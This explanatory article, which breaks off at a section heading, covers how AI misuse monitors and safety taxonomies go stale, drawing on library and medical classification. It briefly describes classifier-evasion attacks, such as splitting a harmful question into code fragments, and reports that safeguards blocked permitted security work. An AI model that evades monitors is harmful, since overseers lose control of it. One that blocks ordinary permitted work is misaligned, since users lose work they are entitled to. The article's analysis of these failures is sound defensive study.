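# Keeping safety concept taxonomies up to date as models and threats change

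## What is a safety concept taxonomy, and what in it can go out of date?

A safety concept taxonomy is an organised list of the dangerous or unwanted things an AI system might do, or help someone else do, with a written definition for each entry. Typical entries are helping with biological weapons, cyber attacks or fraud, and deception by the model itself. AI developers use these lists to decide what their models should refuse, to count incidents, and to train monitors, which are automatic detectors that run alongside a model and flag text belonging to a category. Some monitors read the conversation, while others read the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the conversation.

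Every such list goes out of date as attackers find new methods, developers redraw category boundaries, and new models replace old ones. A monitor labelled "cyber misuse" will keep producing flags after any of these changes, and the flags will look the same as before. Librarians and medical coders have dealt with outdated classifications for far longer than AI developers have, but they can read a new edition of the rules, while a small trained detector reflects only the examples it was trained on.

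Cyber misuse is a good category to follow through the whole process because its boundary is hard to draw. Security professionals are paid to break into computers with permission. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose the cyber domain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* because harmful requests look very much like valuable defensive ones, and somewhat like everyday programming.

### From a written rule to a blocked request

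The process starts with a category definition, the written rule for what falls inside a category and what doesn't. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an unusually detailed one after it redeployed its model Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. It sorts cyber requests into four groups:

- Prohibited use: ransomware, other malware, and the covert channels through which attackers steer infected machines.
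- High-risk dual use: penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), privilege escalation and exploit development. Professionals do this work daily, and only authorisation separates it from crime.
- Low-risk dual use: scanning public systems, or finding vulnerabilities that other models and tools can already find.
- Benign use: secure coding, debugging, patching, log analysis, and even taking malware apart to study it.

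A further list puts some neighbouring topics, such as game cheating and fraud without malware, outside the scope of these classifiers altogether.

Anthropic reserves the right to add or remove prohibited items, but what one high-risk item covers can also change without any edit. "High-uplift vulnerability finding" means finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, so some requests move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a stronger model. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, shows the same effect. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, in December 2021 would have given attackers something new, but finding it today has a severity of zero because it gives them nothing.

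Developers train the detector on examples labelled according to the definition. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts curate and label attack requests, such as "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" (a way of smuggling commands into a database). The experts also labelled "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as "Explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited the Apache Struts vulnerability". The rest of the harmless material was ordinary chat and coding traffic. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, which deals with biological weapons, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic instead had Claude models write about 70,000 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless, from a document listing permitted and restricted content. With either method, any distortion in the examples carries over to the detector, however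 good the definition is.

A trained detector gives each request a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a request is flagged. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors, with a weight of 50 for false flags on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false flags on hard negatives. One extra percentage point of false flags on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks, because attacks are rare compared with ordinary traffic. Anthropic was more willing to accept false flags with Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose, which Anthropic made much wider than in any earlier launch. Readers could not infer either choice from the category definitions alone.

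The last part of the taxonomy is the action the system takes. When Fable 5's classifier fires on a cyber request, the user sees a notice, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Other systems log the request or pass it to a second classifier that uses more compute. The action can also depend on who is asking, so the same request in the same category may be answered for one account and blocked for another. Since 6 October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered vetted professionals three tiers of access: the lowest covers malware analysis, the next covers exploit development, and the highest covers authorised testing of power grids.

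Even on the day of release, the detector does not flag exactly the requests that the policy forbids. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple security holes in his own project. Claude found one that a single line of code could fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic's usage policy, in its version of 12 November 2026, expressly allows security research on systems people own, and adds that a block doesn't by itself mean a violation. This is one man's experience, and he did not name the model. But Anthropic had written a month earlier, in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work".

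### What the detector computes

Before a language model begins its answer, each of its layers turns the text into lists of numbers called activations. Real models have thousands of activations per layer for every token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a simpler model has only three, and that the SQL injection request produces (2, 1, 0) and the Equifax question produces (2, 0, 1).

An activation monitor is a small classifier that takes such numbers as input. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. With weights of 0.5, 1 and −1, the injection request scores 0.5×2 + 1×1 − 1×0 = 2, and the Equifax question scores 0.5×2 + 1×0 − 1×1 = 0. A threshold of 1 then flags the injection request but not the Equifax question. Training adjusts the weights until labelled attacks score high and labelled harmless requests score low.

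Each token in a text gets its own score, and the designer has to combine them. Averaging all the scores hides a short attack in a long document, while taking the maximum lets one odd token trigger a flag. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains its probe on averages over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that only a sustained run of suspicious scores counts.

A sparse autoencoder feature is found first and named afterwards. The autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each of a model's activations from a few directions out of a large set. Researchers then look at which texts trigger a direction and name it. In the invented model, one such feature might measure the first number, reading 2 for the injection request, 2 for the Equifax question and perhaps 0 for a cake recipe. "Hacking" would be a fair name for this feature,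 but it could not distinguish attack from defence. Features can still be used as inputs to a monitor. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that a probe on the peak values of such features did better than a probe on raw activations. Anthropic used features to investigate the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, which is a different task from monitoring live traffic. A second autoencoder trained on the same model may find different features.

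Recall and the false positive rate are two measures of how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. Suppose a monitor flags any request that scores above a threshold, and it scores three attacks at 2.0, 1.6 and 0.7 and four harmless requests at 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −0.5. At a threshold of 1, it flags two of the three attacks, for a recall of 67%, and one of the four harmless requests, for a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 1.5 removes the false flag and keeps recall at 67%. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 catches every attack and leaves the false positive rate at 25%.

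AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random true case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs, and the attack scores higher in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

This last measure, AUROC, can greatly overstate how useful a monitor is. A service with a million harmless requests a day would produce 10,000 false flags at a false positive rate of 1%, and 1,000 at a rate of 0.1%, so developers care about the low end of the range. Ordinary AUROC gives that end very little weight. A monitor that caught no attacks at false positive rates below 0.1%, and every attack at higher rates, would have an AUROC of 0.999. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore measure the area on a logarithmic scale, between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%.

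The alternative to reading activations is to have another language model read the conversation, which costs more. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the added cost of screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku at about 25% of the running cost. A probe needs less extra computation because it reuses activations the main model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter open model takes 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate language model with four billion parameters.

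The comparison between probes and text classifiers is less one-sided on accuracy. In the earlier of these two studies, the better probes were about as accurate as a text classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, and larger text classifiers were more accurate. The later study found that probes and text classifiers make fairly independent mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic also says that attackers find internal representations much harder to manipulate than outputs, but Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their own methods did little against attackers who adapt.

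When keeping a taxonomy up to date, how much a detector depends on a particular model matters more than what it costs to run. A text monitor can stay in place when the developer swaps the underlying model, whereas a probe's weights have meaning only in one model's internal coordinates.

### Who runs such monitors

Google DeepMind has developed probes for cyber misuse. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings "informed" the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. They experimented on Gemini 2.5 Flash and do not claim that the deployed probes are the ones in the paper.

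Anthropic has developed probes for two areas. One is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a linear probe that screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates suspicious ones to a text classifier. They tried it on production traffic in December 2025. Of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 5,500 and the whole system flagged about 50. They call this a "shadow deployment", which normally means scoring live traffic without acting on it, but they also describe the flag rate as the share of queries refused. Anthropic's own summary for general readers describes the test only as a month of deployment, so it is unclear whether the system blocked any queries.

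Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying "probes" on Claude's internal activity to detect cyber misuse. SC Media linked them to Claude Opus 4.6, and Cyber Security News put their number at six. An outside summary of the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, confirms the approach. *Section 3* lists three categories that the probes monitor, including prohibited use. Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers only as "smaller automated AI systems" and doesn't specify whether they read text or activations, which makes Fable 5 poor evidence about probes, though it is good evidence about definitions and thresholds.

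### Four things that can change

A little notation keeps the possible changes apart. Let x be a request and φ_M(x) the activations that model M computes for it. Let h be the detector, which turns activations into a score, and t the threshold. The monitor follows one rule:

flag x if h(φ_M(x)) > t

Whether the flag is correct depends on something else, the true label, which comes from version v of the definition:

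true label of x = D_v(x)

A monitor is stale if its accuracy has fallen because some part of these two lines changed after its training. For a monitor that reads text, φ_M(x) is the text itself.

**The requests change (x).** Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had people attack an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers, which examined inputs and outputs separately. Some attackers split a harmful question into fragments, hid them in the functions of a harmless-looking program, and told the model to put them back together. The classifiers missed it, although the definition of a forbidden question had not changed. Tricks like this also make the model less capable. Under one of them, Claude Opus 4's score on a test of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3%. Real misuse changes too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces how it evolved in operations the company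 disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Traffic can also shift without an attacker, as when users start pasting in whole code repositories. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts often fail on very long ones.

**The definition changes (D_v).** According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5 now let every user search source code for vulnerabilities but still block the same search on compiled programs. An earlier version of the rule prohibited requests to check a source file for vulnerabilities, so flagging one was a correct detection. Flagging the same request is now a false positive, even though its text, activations and score are identical. Every stored example of this kind now has the wrong label, and nobody will notice until someone relabels it.

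**The model changes (φ_M).** Developers distinguish between updating an existing model, by fine-tuning or compressing it, and separately training a new one, which has its own internal coordinates. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their probe experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, but their final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its probe reads Sonnet 4.5's activations. If the invented model's successor computed the same information with the second and third numbers swapped, the injection request would give (2, 0, 1) and score 0 on the old probe, while the Equifax question would give (2, 1, 0) and score 2. At the same threshold, the old probe would miss the attack and flag the Equifax question. Real models differ in more complicated ways, and only experiments can show how well a probe works after a change of model.

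**The detector or threshold changes (h, t).** In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic's tests showed that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and it judged the work to be routine defence, but it still trained a new classifier. That classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though Anthropic acknowledges that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Flags increased because the classifier's boundary had moved, and Anthropic's account contains no evidence of an increase in attacks. Anthropic later moved a boundary the other way with an updated biology classifier, which flags far fewer benign requests than it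 did at Fable 5's launch.

In this example, which uses invented figures, an observer sees only the daily number of flags. The service receives a million harmless requests and 1,000 attacks a day, and its monitor starts with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| What happened | True cases | Caught | False flags | Total flags | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 80% |
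| Attacks double | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 2,600 | 80% |
| Definition widens, developer retrains the detector | 2,000 | 1,600 | about 1,000 | about 2,600 | 80% |
| Model update distorts the activations | 1,000 | 600 | 2,000 | 2,600 | 60% |
| Developer lowers the threshold | 1,000 | 900 | 1,700 | 2,600 | 90% |
| Definition widens, nothing else changes | 2,000 | about 800 | about 1,000 | 1,800 | about 40% |

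Four different events produce the same 2,600 flags. In one, the monitor has become better at catching attacks, and in another it has become much worse. The most awkward case is the bottom row, where only the definition changes. The rule that produces flags doesn't use the definition, so the count stays the same while recall falls by half.

Telling the rows apart requires labelled cases. A reference set is a fixed collection of examples labelled under one stated version of the definitions. Because its requests and labels don't change, any change in recall on the set must come from the model, the detector or the threshold. The set doesn't cover new kinds of attack, so somebody has to label a fresh sample of live traffic to find those.

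Public figures about real systems seldom show why the number of blocked requests changed. SC Media relayed complaints about a surge of false positives after the release of Claude Opus 4.7, which arrived together with an updated classifier. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cyber blocks in early testing than Fable 5.1. A more precise detector would explain that fall, but so would a higher threshold, a narrower definition, or a model whose answers set off the classifier less often. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which is a claim about recall that only a test on known attacks can support.

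## How do library classifications change without losing track of the books?

A library book has a classification label on its spine. When the editors of the classification move a subject, the old label stays on the book until a librarian replaces it. Similarly, an AI monitor's stored examples keep their old labels when a developer rewrites a category.

The most widely used library classification is the Dewey Decimal Classification, which the American librarian Melvil Dewey first published in 1876. Mitchell and Vizine-Goetz (2009), in *The Dewey Decimal Classification*, count 138 countries that use it. It has ten main classes, and each further digit narrows the subject: 700 is arts and recreation, 796 is sports, 796.9 is ice and snow sports, and 796.93 is skiing and snowboarding. Many earlier libraries numbered each book by its room and shelf, and had to renumber it whenever it moved. A Dewey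 number records the book's subject instead, so a library can move its books without renumbering them.

### Stable numbers or current knowledge

This works only if the numbers keep their meaning. From the second edition, in 1885, Dewey defended the principle of "integrity of numbers", which meant that a new edition may add detail but shouldn't force libraries to reclassify books they already own. The critical survey *Dewey Decimal Classification (DDC)* recounts that he compared a classification to the pigeonholes of a desk, and thought a man who tore his desk apart every few years to regroup them would seem "a little lacking in balance".

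The opposing principle is "keeping pace with knowledge". Benjamin Custer, who edited the 16th to 19th editions, argued in 1965 that a static scheme would soon be of little use except as a set of addresses, and that a library might then do just as well to arrange its books by author or size. His 17th edition moved many topics, and librarians complained. In *Dewey Today*, a paper from the 1970s, Cockshutt looked back at the reviews and concluded that the critics accepted both principles but worried that the Library of Congress and commercial suppliers would start using the new numbers at once, causing havoc in libraries where readers browse the shelves.

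Dewey's editors have since mostly favored change. Alex Kyrios, who edits the recent versions, and M. P. Satija wrote in 2023 that integrity of numbers still influences every revision, but keeping pace with knowledge is now the "transcendent policy".

### What happens to a number

The *Dewey Decimal Classification glossary*, published by Dewey's owner, the library cooperative OCLC, defines each kind of revision. The mildest is expansion, which adds subdivisions under an existing number. The 23rd edition (2011), for example, gave cloud computing its own number, 004.6782, under 004.678, the number for the Internet. A cloud computing book already classed at 004.678 is still correctly classified, though less precisely than a new one.

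Relocation moves a topic to a number that is neither above nor below the old one in the hierarchy. For the 22nd edition, the editors moved word processing from 652.5, among the business numbers, to 005.52, in computing (OCLC, 2003). OCLC's *New Features in Edition 23* records a similar move in social services, where material on particular groups of young people went from 362.7086 to the new numbers 362.77 and 362.78. After a relocation, older books are in the wrong place because they still carry the old number. If a library owns 40 books on word processing at 652.5 and buys ten more labelled 005.52, a reader who looks only at the new number finds ten of the 50 books, which for a monitor would be a recall of 20%.

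Discontinuation moves a topic up into a broader number, because people have almost stopped publishing on it or because the distinction no longer holds. The 23rd edition discontinued architectural structure from 721 to 720, the number for architecture as a whole. In music, the editors stopped distinguishing between styles of rock and put them all in 781.66. A computer can convert old records to a merged category, but undoing the merger would mean examining the books again, because the shared number doesn't show which style each one is about.

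Reusing an old number for an entirely new meaning is the most dangerous operation, because an outdated label still looks valid. OCLC therefore usually leaves a number vacant for two consecutive editions before reusing it, and Cockshutt mentions an earlier "starvation period" of 25 years. When cinematography moved from 778.5 to 777 in 2011, 777 had been empty since the 14th edition of 1942. But in the 22nd edition, the editors emptied the subdivisions of —029, a suffix for commercial material that classifiers attach to other numbers, and immediately reused them for geography. Systems with permanent identifiers never give an identifier a second meaning.

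In a complete revision, which librarians used to call a "phoenix", the editors keep the base number and rebuild almost everything beneath it. They did this to public administration, at 350, in the 21st edition (1996), and most of the numbers there changed meaning. Notes at individual numbers aren't enough to explain so large a change, so the editors publish two tables. The comparative table lists topics alphabetically with their old and new numbers, and the equivalence table lists the numbers in order, once from old to new and once from new to old. Both are crosswalks, tables that map the categories of one version to those of another.

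### Making room for computers

Dewey's scheme of 1876 had no place for computers. They now occupy 004 to 006, which the editors completely updated for the 22nd edition. The editors added numbers for topics such as markup languages (006.74) and virtual reality (006.8), but much of the subject was already elsewhere in the scheme and had to be brought together. Word processing moved from business, and in the next edition computational linguistics moved from 410.285, among the language numbers, to 006.35. Computer art got a new number, 776, but stayed among the arts because Dewey sorts books by discipline first.

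A developer who adds a category for the misuse of AI agents would face the same job. Many of the relevant cases would already be filed under fraud or cyber attacks, and someone would have to decide which to move.

### Who decides, and when a change takes effect

The Dewey editors work at the Library of Congress, near the cataloguers who assign Dewey numbers to new books and notice new subjects early. There were five editors in 2009. They watch the subject literature, the news and WorldCat, OCLC's joint catalogue of library holdings. Every change goes to the Editorial Policy Committee, a ten-member international board that advises the editors and OCLC. The American Library Association and OCLC run the committee together. Translators receive the drafts when the committee does. Cockshutt, who followed the committee's meetings from 1970, counted two or three theorists and seven or eight pragmatists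 among its members.

Ordinary users had less influence for a long time. They could comment on occasional papers about subjects such as graphic novels and flowering plants, which OCLC's *Discussion papers* lists. Since February 2019 they have been able to comment on all proposals before these take effect, and to submit their own, according to OCLC's *The Dewey Decimal Classification needs you!*

Meanwhile the printed edition has lost its importance. OCLC released Dewey on CD-ROM in 1993 and on the web, as WebDewey, in 2000. By 2003 it was updating WebDewey every quarter, and by 2019 several times a week. While new editions still appeared, the editors released small changes as they were ready and saved the more disruptive ones for the next edition, so libraries could prepare. Kyrios has said there are no plans for an edition after the 23rd. The label "Edition 23" covers fifteen years of changes,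 so anyone who wants to know what a number meant when a cataloguer assigned it needs the date as well as the edition.

That makes the record of changes more important. Before each printed edition, the editors used to decide which notes about a topic's former number to delete. WebDewey now shows all these moves in a History box (OCLC, 2017). *Dewey Decimal Classification (DDC)* argues that each change should also come with its reasons and sources, and gives the detailed classification of fishes as an example, since biologists have several competing ones.

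### Who pays for the old books

OCLC pays for the editing, but libraries must pay for their own relabelling, and few can afford to redo the whole collection after every update. Under the cheaper routine in Newport Public Library's *Discontinuations and Relocations*, cataloguers working with an older record compare its number with those of recent books on the same topic, and change the older numbers "as needed" to bring the books together.

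Shared cataloguing has made keeping the old numbers less attractive. Most libraries import ready-made records, so new books arrive with current numbers, and a library that wanted to stay with an earlier version would have to reclassify each purchase itself. *Dewey Decimal Classification (DDC)* concludes that the old problem of reclassification has become much less pressing. That is true for new purchases, but older books still have the labels they were given when the library bought them.

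### Literary warrant and rare subjects

Dewey's editors create a class when there are enough works to put in it, a rule called literary warrant. Gluten-free cooking, for example, has enough books to have its own number, 641.5639311. For the 16th edition (1958), the editors presumed that a number needed subdividing once American libraries held more than twenty titles that would fall in it. The next edition lowered this threshold to "more than ten to twenty". A topic with too few works gets "standing room" inside a broader number, and cataloguers may not add further digits for it.

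The rule prevents clutter, but editors apply it imperfectly. *Dewey Decimal Classification (DDC)* found that the 23rd edition had no entry for "knowledge organization", a subject with many books, while the numbers for swifts and one genus of ducks retrieved none. The result also depends on which collections the editors look at. A 2006 study of music from Trinidad and Tobago found the music hard to classify with Dewey because editors had often not counted the local literature.

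Literary warrant measures how much people write about a subject, which is a poor guide to how serious it is. When a library gives a rare subject only standing room within a broader class, readers have to search longer. In a safety taxonomy, the same rule would be dangerous. Attempts to build biological weapons are a tiny share of an AI service's traffic, and a developer who created categories only by volume would put them in a broader category, where nobody could count them separately or set a stricter threshold for them. Severity alone must therefore be enough to justify a category. Volume still matters, though, because a category with no cases gives the developer no real examples for training or testing a detector.

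### The heading "Illegal aliens"

Few readers care which number a book has, but people do argue about the words libraries use to describe it. The Library of Congress Subject Headings, which thousands of libraries use, are standard phrases that cataloguers attach to records so that one search finds everything on a topic.

The Library of Congress had used "Illegal aliens" as a heading since 1993, according to The Washington Times (2016). In 2014, students at Dartmouth College came across it while doing research and, with the college's librarians, petitioned the Library to use "Undocumented immigrants" instead. The Library refused. The American Library Association then asked it to reconsider, arguing that both "aliens" and "illegal aliens" were pejorative.

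In March 2016 the Library agreed to drop the heading but rejected the students' replacement, reasoning that many of the people concerned have documents. It chose "Noncitizens" for the people and "Unauthorized immigration" for the practice. Roll Call's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term 'Illegal Aliens'* (2016) reported that about 6,900 catalogue records needed revision.

The Library had treated this as routine, part of a batch of nearly 100 outdated headings. Within weeks Diane Black, a Republican congresswoman from Tennessee, introduced a bill to forbid these particular changes. C&RL News' *Washington Hotline* quotes the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which supported the bill and called the new headings a "blatant capitulation to political correctness". US immigration law uses the word "alien". Congress eventually required the Library to publish a clear procedure for changing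 headings and to open it to comment from stakeholders, including those in Congress.

The old heading stayed in use for another five years. In November 2021 the Library announced that "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration" would replace "Aliens" and "Illegal aliens", and it made the change that December. The new wording still used "illegal", but for the act rather than the person. The president of the American Library Association (2021) welcomed the end of headings that were "outdated and dehumanizing". Senators Ted Cruz and Mike Braun called the decision "Orwellian", while some librarians found the new language dehumanising too, according to *Illegal aliens (Library of Congress Subject Heading)*.

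The Library had renamed the category and also split it in two. A book that used to be under "Illegal aliens" now needs both new headings, and one of them, "Noncitizens," also covers people who live in the country lawfully. To find the old group of books, a reader has to search for records with both headings, and even that search will return some books that never belonged to the group, such as a study of what lawful residents think about illegal immigration. A crosswalk can map the old category to the two new ones used together, but the two sets of books will not match exactly.

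### Lake Ontario and Lake America

The disputes of 2025 and 2026 were about place names. After President Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico and Denali by executive order, the Library proposed 45 changes to its headings. Its *Tentative Monthly List 12 LCSH 2 (February 13, 2025)* set 18 February as the deadline for comments, but cataloguers received the announcement only that day. In a letter reprinted by the blog Stephen's Lighthouse, the American Library Association's subject committee objected that the changes were "not based on literary warrant, but political concerns". The name "Gulf of America" was less than a month old. The Library replied that it defers to the US Board on Geographic Names, and it changed the headings in March.

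The next change was faster. Trump ordered the renaming of Lake Ontario on 27 August 2026, and the Library scheduled its proposal on 3 September and approved "America, Lake" on 11 September. This time it allowed no comments and cited a 1947 law on standardising geographic names. Fox (2026), in *Library of Congress*, points out that under the Library's instructions cataloguers should prefer the Board's names but also consult other authorities, and that the Library departs from the Board elsewhere, for example by using "Great Britain" for the United Kingdom. Proposals from outside can take far longer. The Library's *Tentative Monthly List 05 LCSH (May 2025)*, which includes a proposal to rename "African American History Month" as "Black History Month", was open for comment until March 2026.

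The Library of Congress did document the change to Lake Ontario's heading well. Its *Tentative Monthly List 09 LCSH 2 (September 2026)* keeps the lake's record number, retains the old name as a "Former heading" so that searches for it still work, and notes the month of the change. But the people who have to use a well-documented revision may still not agree with it. Librarianship.ca's *Library and Archives Canada adds “Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)”* (2026) reported that on 25 September Library and Archives Canada told its staff to stop assigning the American heading and created its own, "Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)". New records in the two national libraries now use different headings for the same lake, so a catalogue that combines them needs a crosswalk to bring the books together.

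## How does medical coding keep its figures comparable across revisions?

When health statisticians move a disease to a new code, its published death count changes, and readers who don't know about the move will think the disease has become rarer or more common. Medical coders can't prevent these breaks, but they can measure them by classifying the same deaths under both the old and new rules.

Medical coders use the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains. Countries use it to count causes of death, and many also use it for hospital statistics and payments. American statisticians have used it since 1900 and have switched to a new revision roughly every ten years, though ICD-9 lasted from 1979 to 1998. ICD-10 replaced it for deaths from 1999. ICD-11 came into effect internationally in January 2022, and WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026)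 reports that 132 countries are at some stage of introducing it.

### One store of concepts, several lists

ICD-11 keeps its medical concepts in a store called the Foundation, separate from the lists used for counting. According to WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022), the Foundation contains diseases, injuries, symptoms and external causes at every level of detail, from "injury of the arm" to "laceration of the skin of the thumb".

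An entry in the Foundation can have several parents. Cancer of the oesophagus, for example, is both a cancer and a disease of the digestive system. In a statistical list, a death recorded under both parents would be counted twice, so WHO builds separate "tabular lists" from the Foundation. Each category in these lists has exactly one parent, and the categories cover every case without overlapping. The main list has more than 17,000 categories. Dermatologists or neurologists can have their own lists. Figures from a short list still agree with those from a long one because both lists come from the same Foundation.

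Coders can also add detail without adding categories by combining codes. The AIHW, Australia's national health statistics agency, gives the example of someone who breaks a hip on the stairs at school. One code stands for the fracture, another for the fall, and five more for the right side, the type of break, the unbroken skin, the stairs and the school. A classification with a separate category for every such combination would be unmanageable.

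When a condition has more than one parent category, someone still has to decide which one counts in the statistics. WHO's first rule is that a condition moves only if there is a rationale and a documented change in what is known about its cause or prevention. If it could reasonably go in either of two places, it stays where it was. Some contributors wanted eye injuries in the chapter on eyes, but WHO left them among the injuries. This is a weaker version of Dewey's "integrity of numbers", because it favors the old location only when either place would be reasonable.

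### Who can change the ICD, and how often

Anyone who uses the classification can propose a change on WHO's online platform. The proposal must cite its sources and present scientific evidence. Reviewers then consider whether it is medically sound and suits the category's purpose, such as counting deaths. Other users can read and comment on proposals. WHO has processed more than 18,000 proposals from 99 countries.

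Accepted changes take effect at different speeds, depending on how much they would disturb the figures:

- WHO updates the Foundation and the index of search terms continuously.
- A new official release with minor changes comes out every year.
- Changes to the main codes, including new and retired ones, wait for a release every five years.
- Changes to the coding rules that would significantly affect the statistics wait for a ten-year cycle.

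WHO announced the current release of ICD-11 on 16 February 2026 (WHO, *ICD-11 2026 Release*, 2026). Its version label is "2026-01" (WHO, *Release Notes for ICD API version 2.6*).

Each country then decides when to apply an update. WHO's Q&A page, *ICD-11 Implementation*, states that governments may stay with ICD-10 for as long as they need to, without penalty. Australia endorsed ICD-11 in 2019 but has not yet decided whether to use it, according to the AIHW. Governments can also add national subcategories, provided these don't conflict with the Foundation. Two countries' figures for the same year may therefore follow different revisions, so comparing them takes as much care as comparing figures from different decades.

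### How a death gets its code

A doctor who certifies a death fills in a form with two parts. Part I gives the chain of events that led to the death, from the immediate cause back to the underlying cause, which is the disease or injury that began the chain. Part II lists other conditions that contributed. Most published statistics use only the underlying cause.

On a correctly completed death certificate, the underlying cause is on the lowest line used in Part I. But doctors sometimes write the chain of causes in reverse, or put "cardiac arrest", which is almost useless for statistics. WHO has standard rules for choosing the most informative cause in such cases, and software applies them to most certificates. So the number of deaths recorded for a disease depends on the selection rules as well as the definition of the disease, and a new revision can change either.

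### The same deaths, coded twice

Before publishing any figures under ICD-10, the US National Center for Health Statistics needed to know how much the new revision would shift them. Its staff recoded 1996 death certificates, which already had ICD-9 codes, under ICD-10. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) reported the first results, from 1,852,671 deaths, or 80% of the 1996 total. The software had rejected about a fifth of the certificates, and staff had time to code only 13,703 of those by hand. The sample was therefore not random, and the centre published no comparability ratios for causes that the sample covered badly, such as deaths in pregnancy.

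For each cause i, the comparability ratio is

C_i = (deaths from cause i under ICD-10) / (deaths from cause i under ICD-9)

with both counts taken from the same certificates. The two counts also have to cover the same group of conditions. The old summary tables had a heading for "accidents and adverse effects", while the new ones listed accidents alone. Dividing one by the other would have mixed a change of heading with a change in coding, so the statisticians first worked out which ICD-9 codes belonged under each of the new headings.

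| Cause of death | Deaths under ICD-9 | Deaths under ICD-10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.6982 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.5536 |
| Septicaemia (blood poisoning) | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.1949 |
| Kidney failure | 18,758 | 24,290 | 1.2949 |
| Heart disease | 624,405 | 615,564 | 0.9858 |
| Kidney cancer | 9,521 | 9,521 | 1.0000 |
| All other diseases | 122,107 | 109,853 | 0.8996 |

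ICD-10 attributes 30% fewer deaths to pneumonia than ICD-9 did because it applies a selection rule more widely. Under both revisions, coders pass over a condition that is obviously the direct consequence of something else on the certificate. Pneumonia is often the last stage of another illness, and ICD-10 greatly lengthened the list of illnesses it can follow from. If a certificate listed pneumonia in Part I and a stroke in Part II, ICD-9 coders often counted a pneumonia death, whereas ICD-10 coders count a stroke death. Influenza, which this rule hardly affects, had a comparability ratio (ICD-10 deaths divided by ICD-9 deaths) of 1.0088.

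The Alzheimer's figure rose because ICD-10 broadened the category. ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis, so if a doctor wrote "Alzheimer's-type dementia", coders filed the death under presenile dementia, a separate category. Under ICD-10, any mention of Alzheimer's is enough. About 95% of the increase came from deaths previously coded as presenile dementia.

### What an uncorrected trend shows

The United States recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998, the last year of ICD-9, and 63,686 in 1999. On a chart this is a fall of 30.7% in a single year, which would be a triumph for public health. To correct it, the statisticians multiplied the 1998 figure by the comparability ratio:

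91,871 × 0.6982 = 64,144

The 1999 figure is 0.7% lower than 64,144. The age-adjusted death rate fell by 2.9% with the correction, compared with 32.1% without it.

For Alzheimer's disease, an uncorrected chart would have misled people in the other direction. The same ratio method converts the 22,725 deaths in 1998 to about 35,300 under ICD-10, so the chart would have shown a large increase even if nobody's health had changed. The ranking of causes also changed. For the same deaths in 1996, Alzheimer's was outside the ten leading causes under ICD-9 but eighth under ICD-10, while chronic liver disease dropped out of the ten. A developer could calculate such a ratio for an AI monitor by running the old and new versions on the same conversations.

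### Why the ratio has limits

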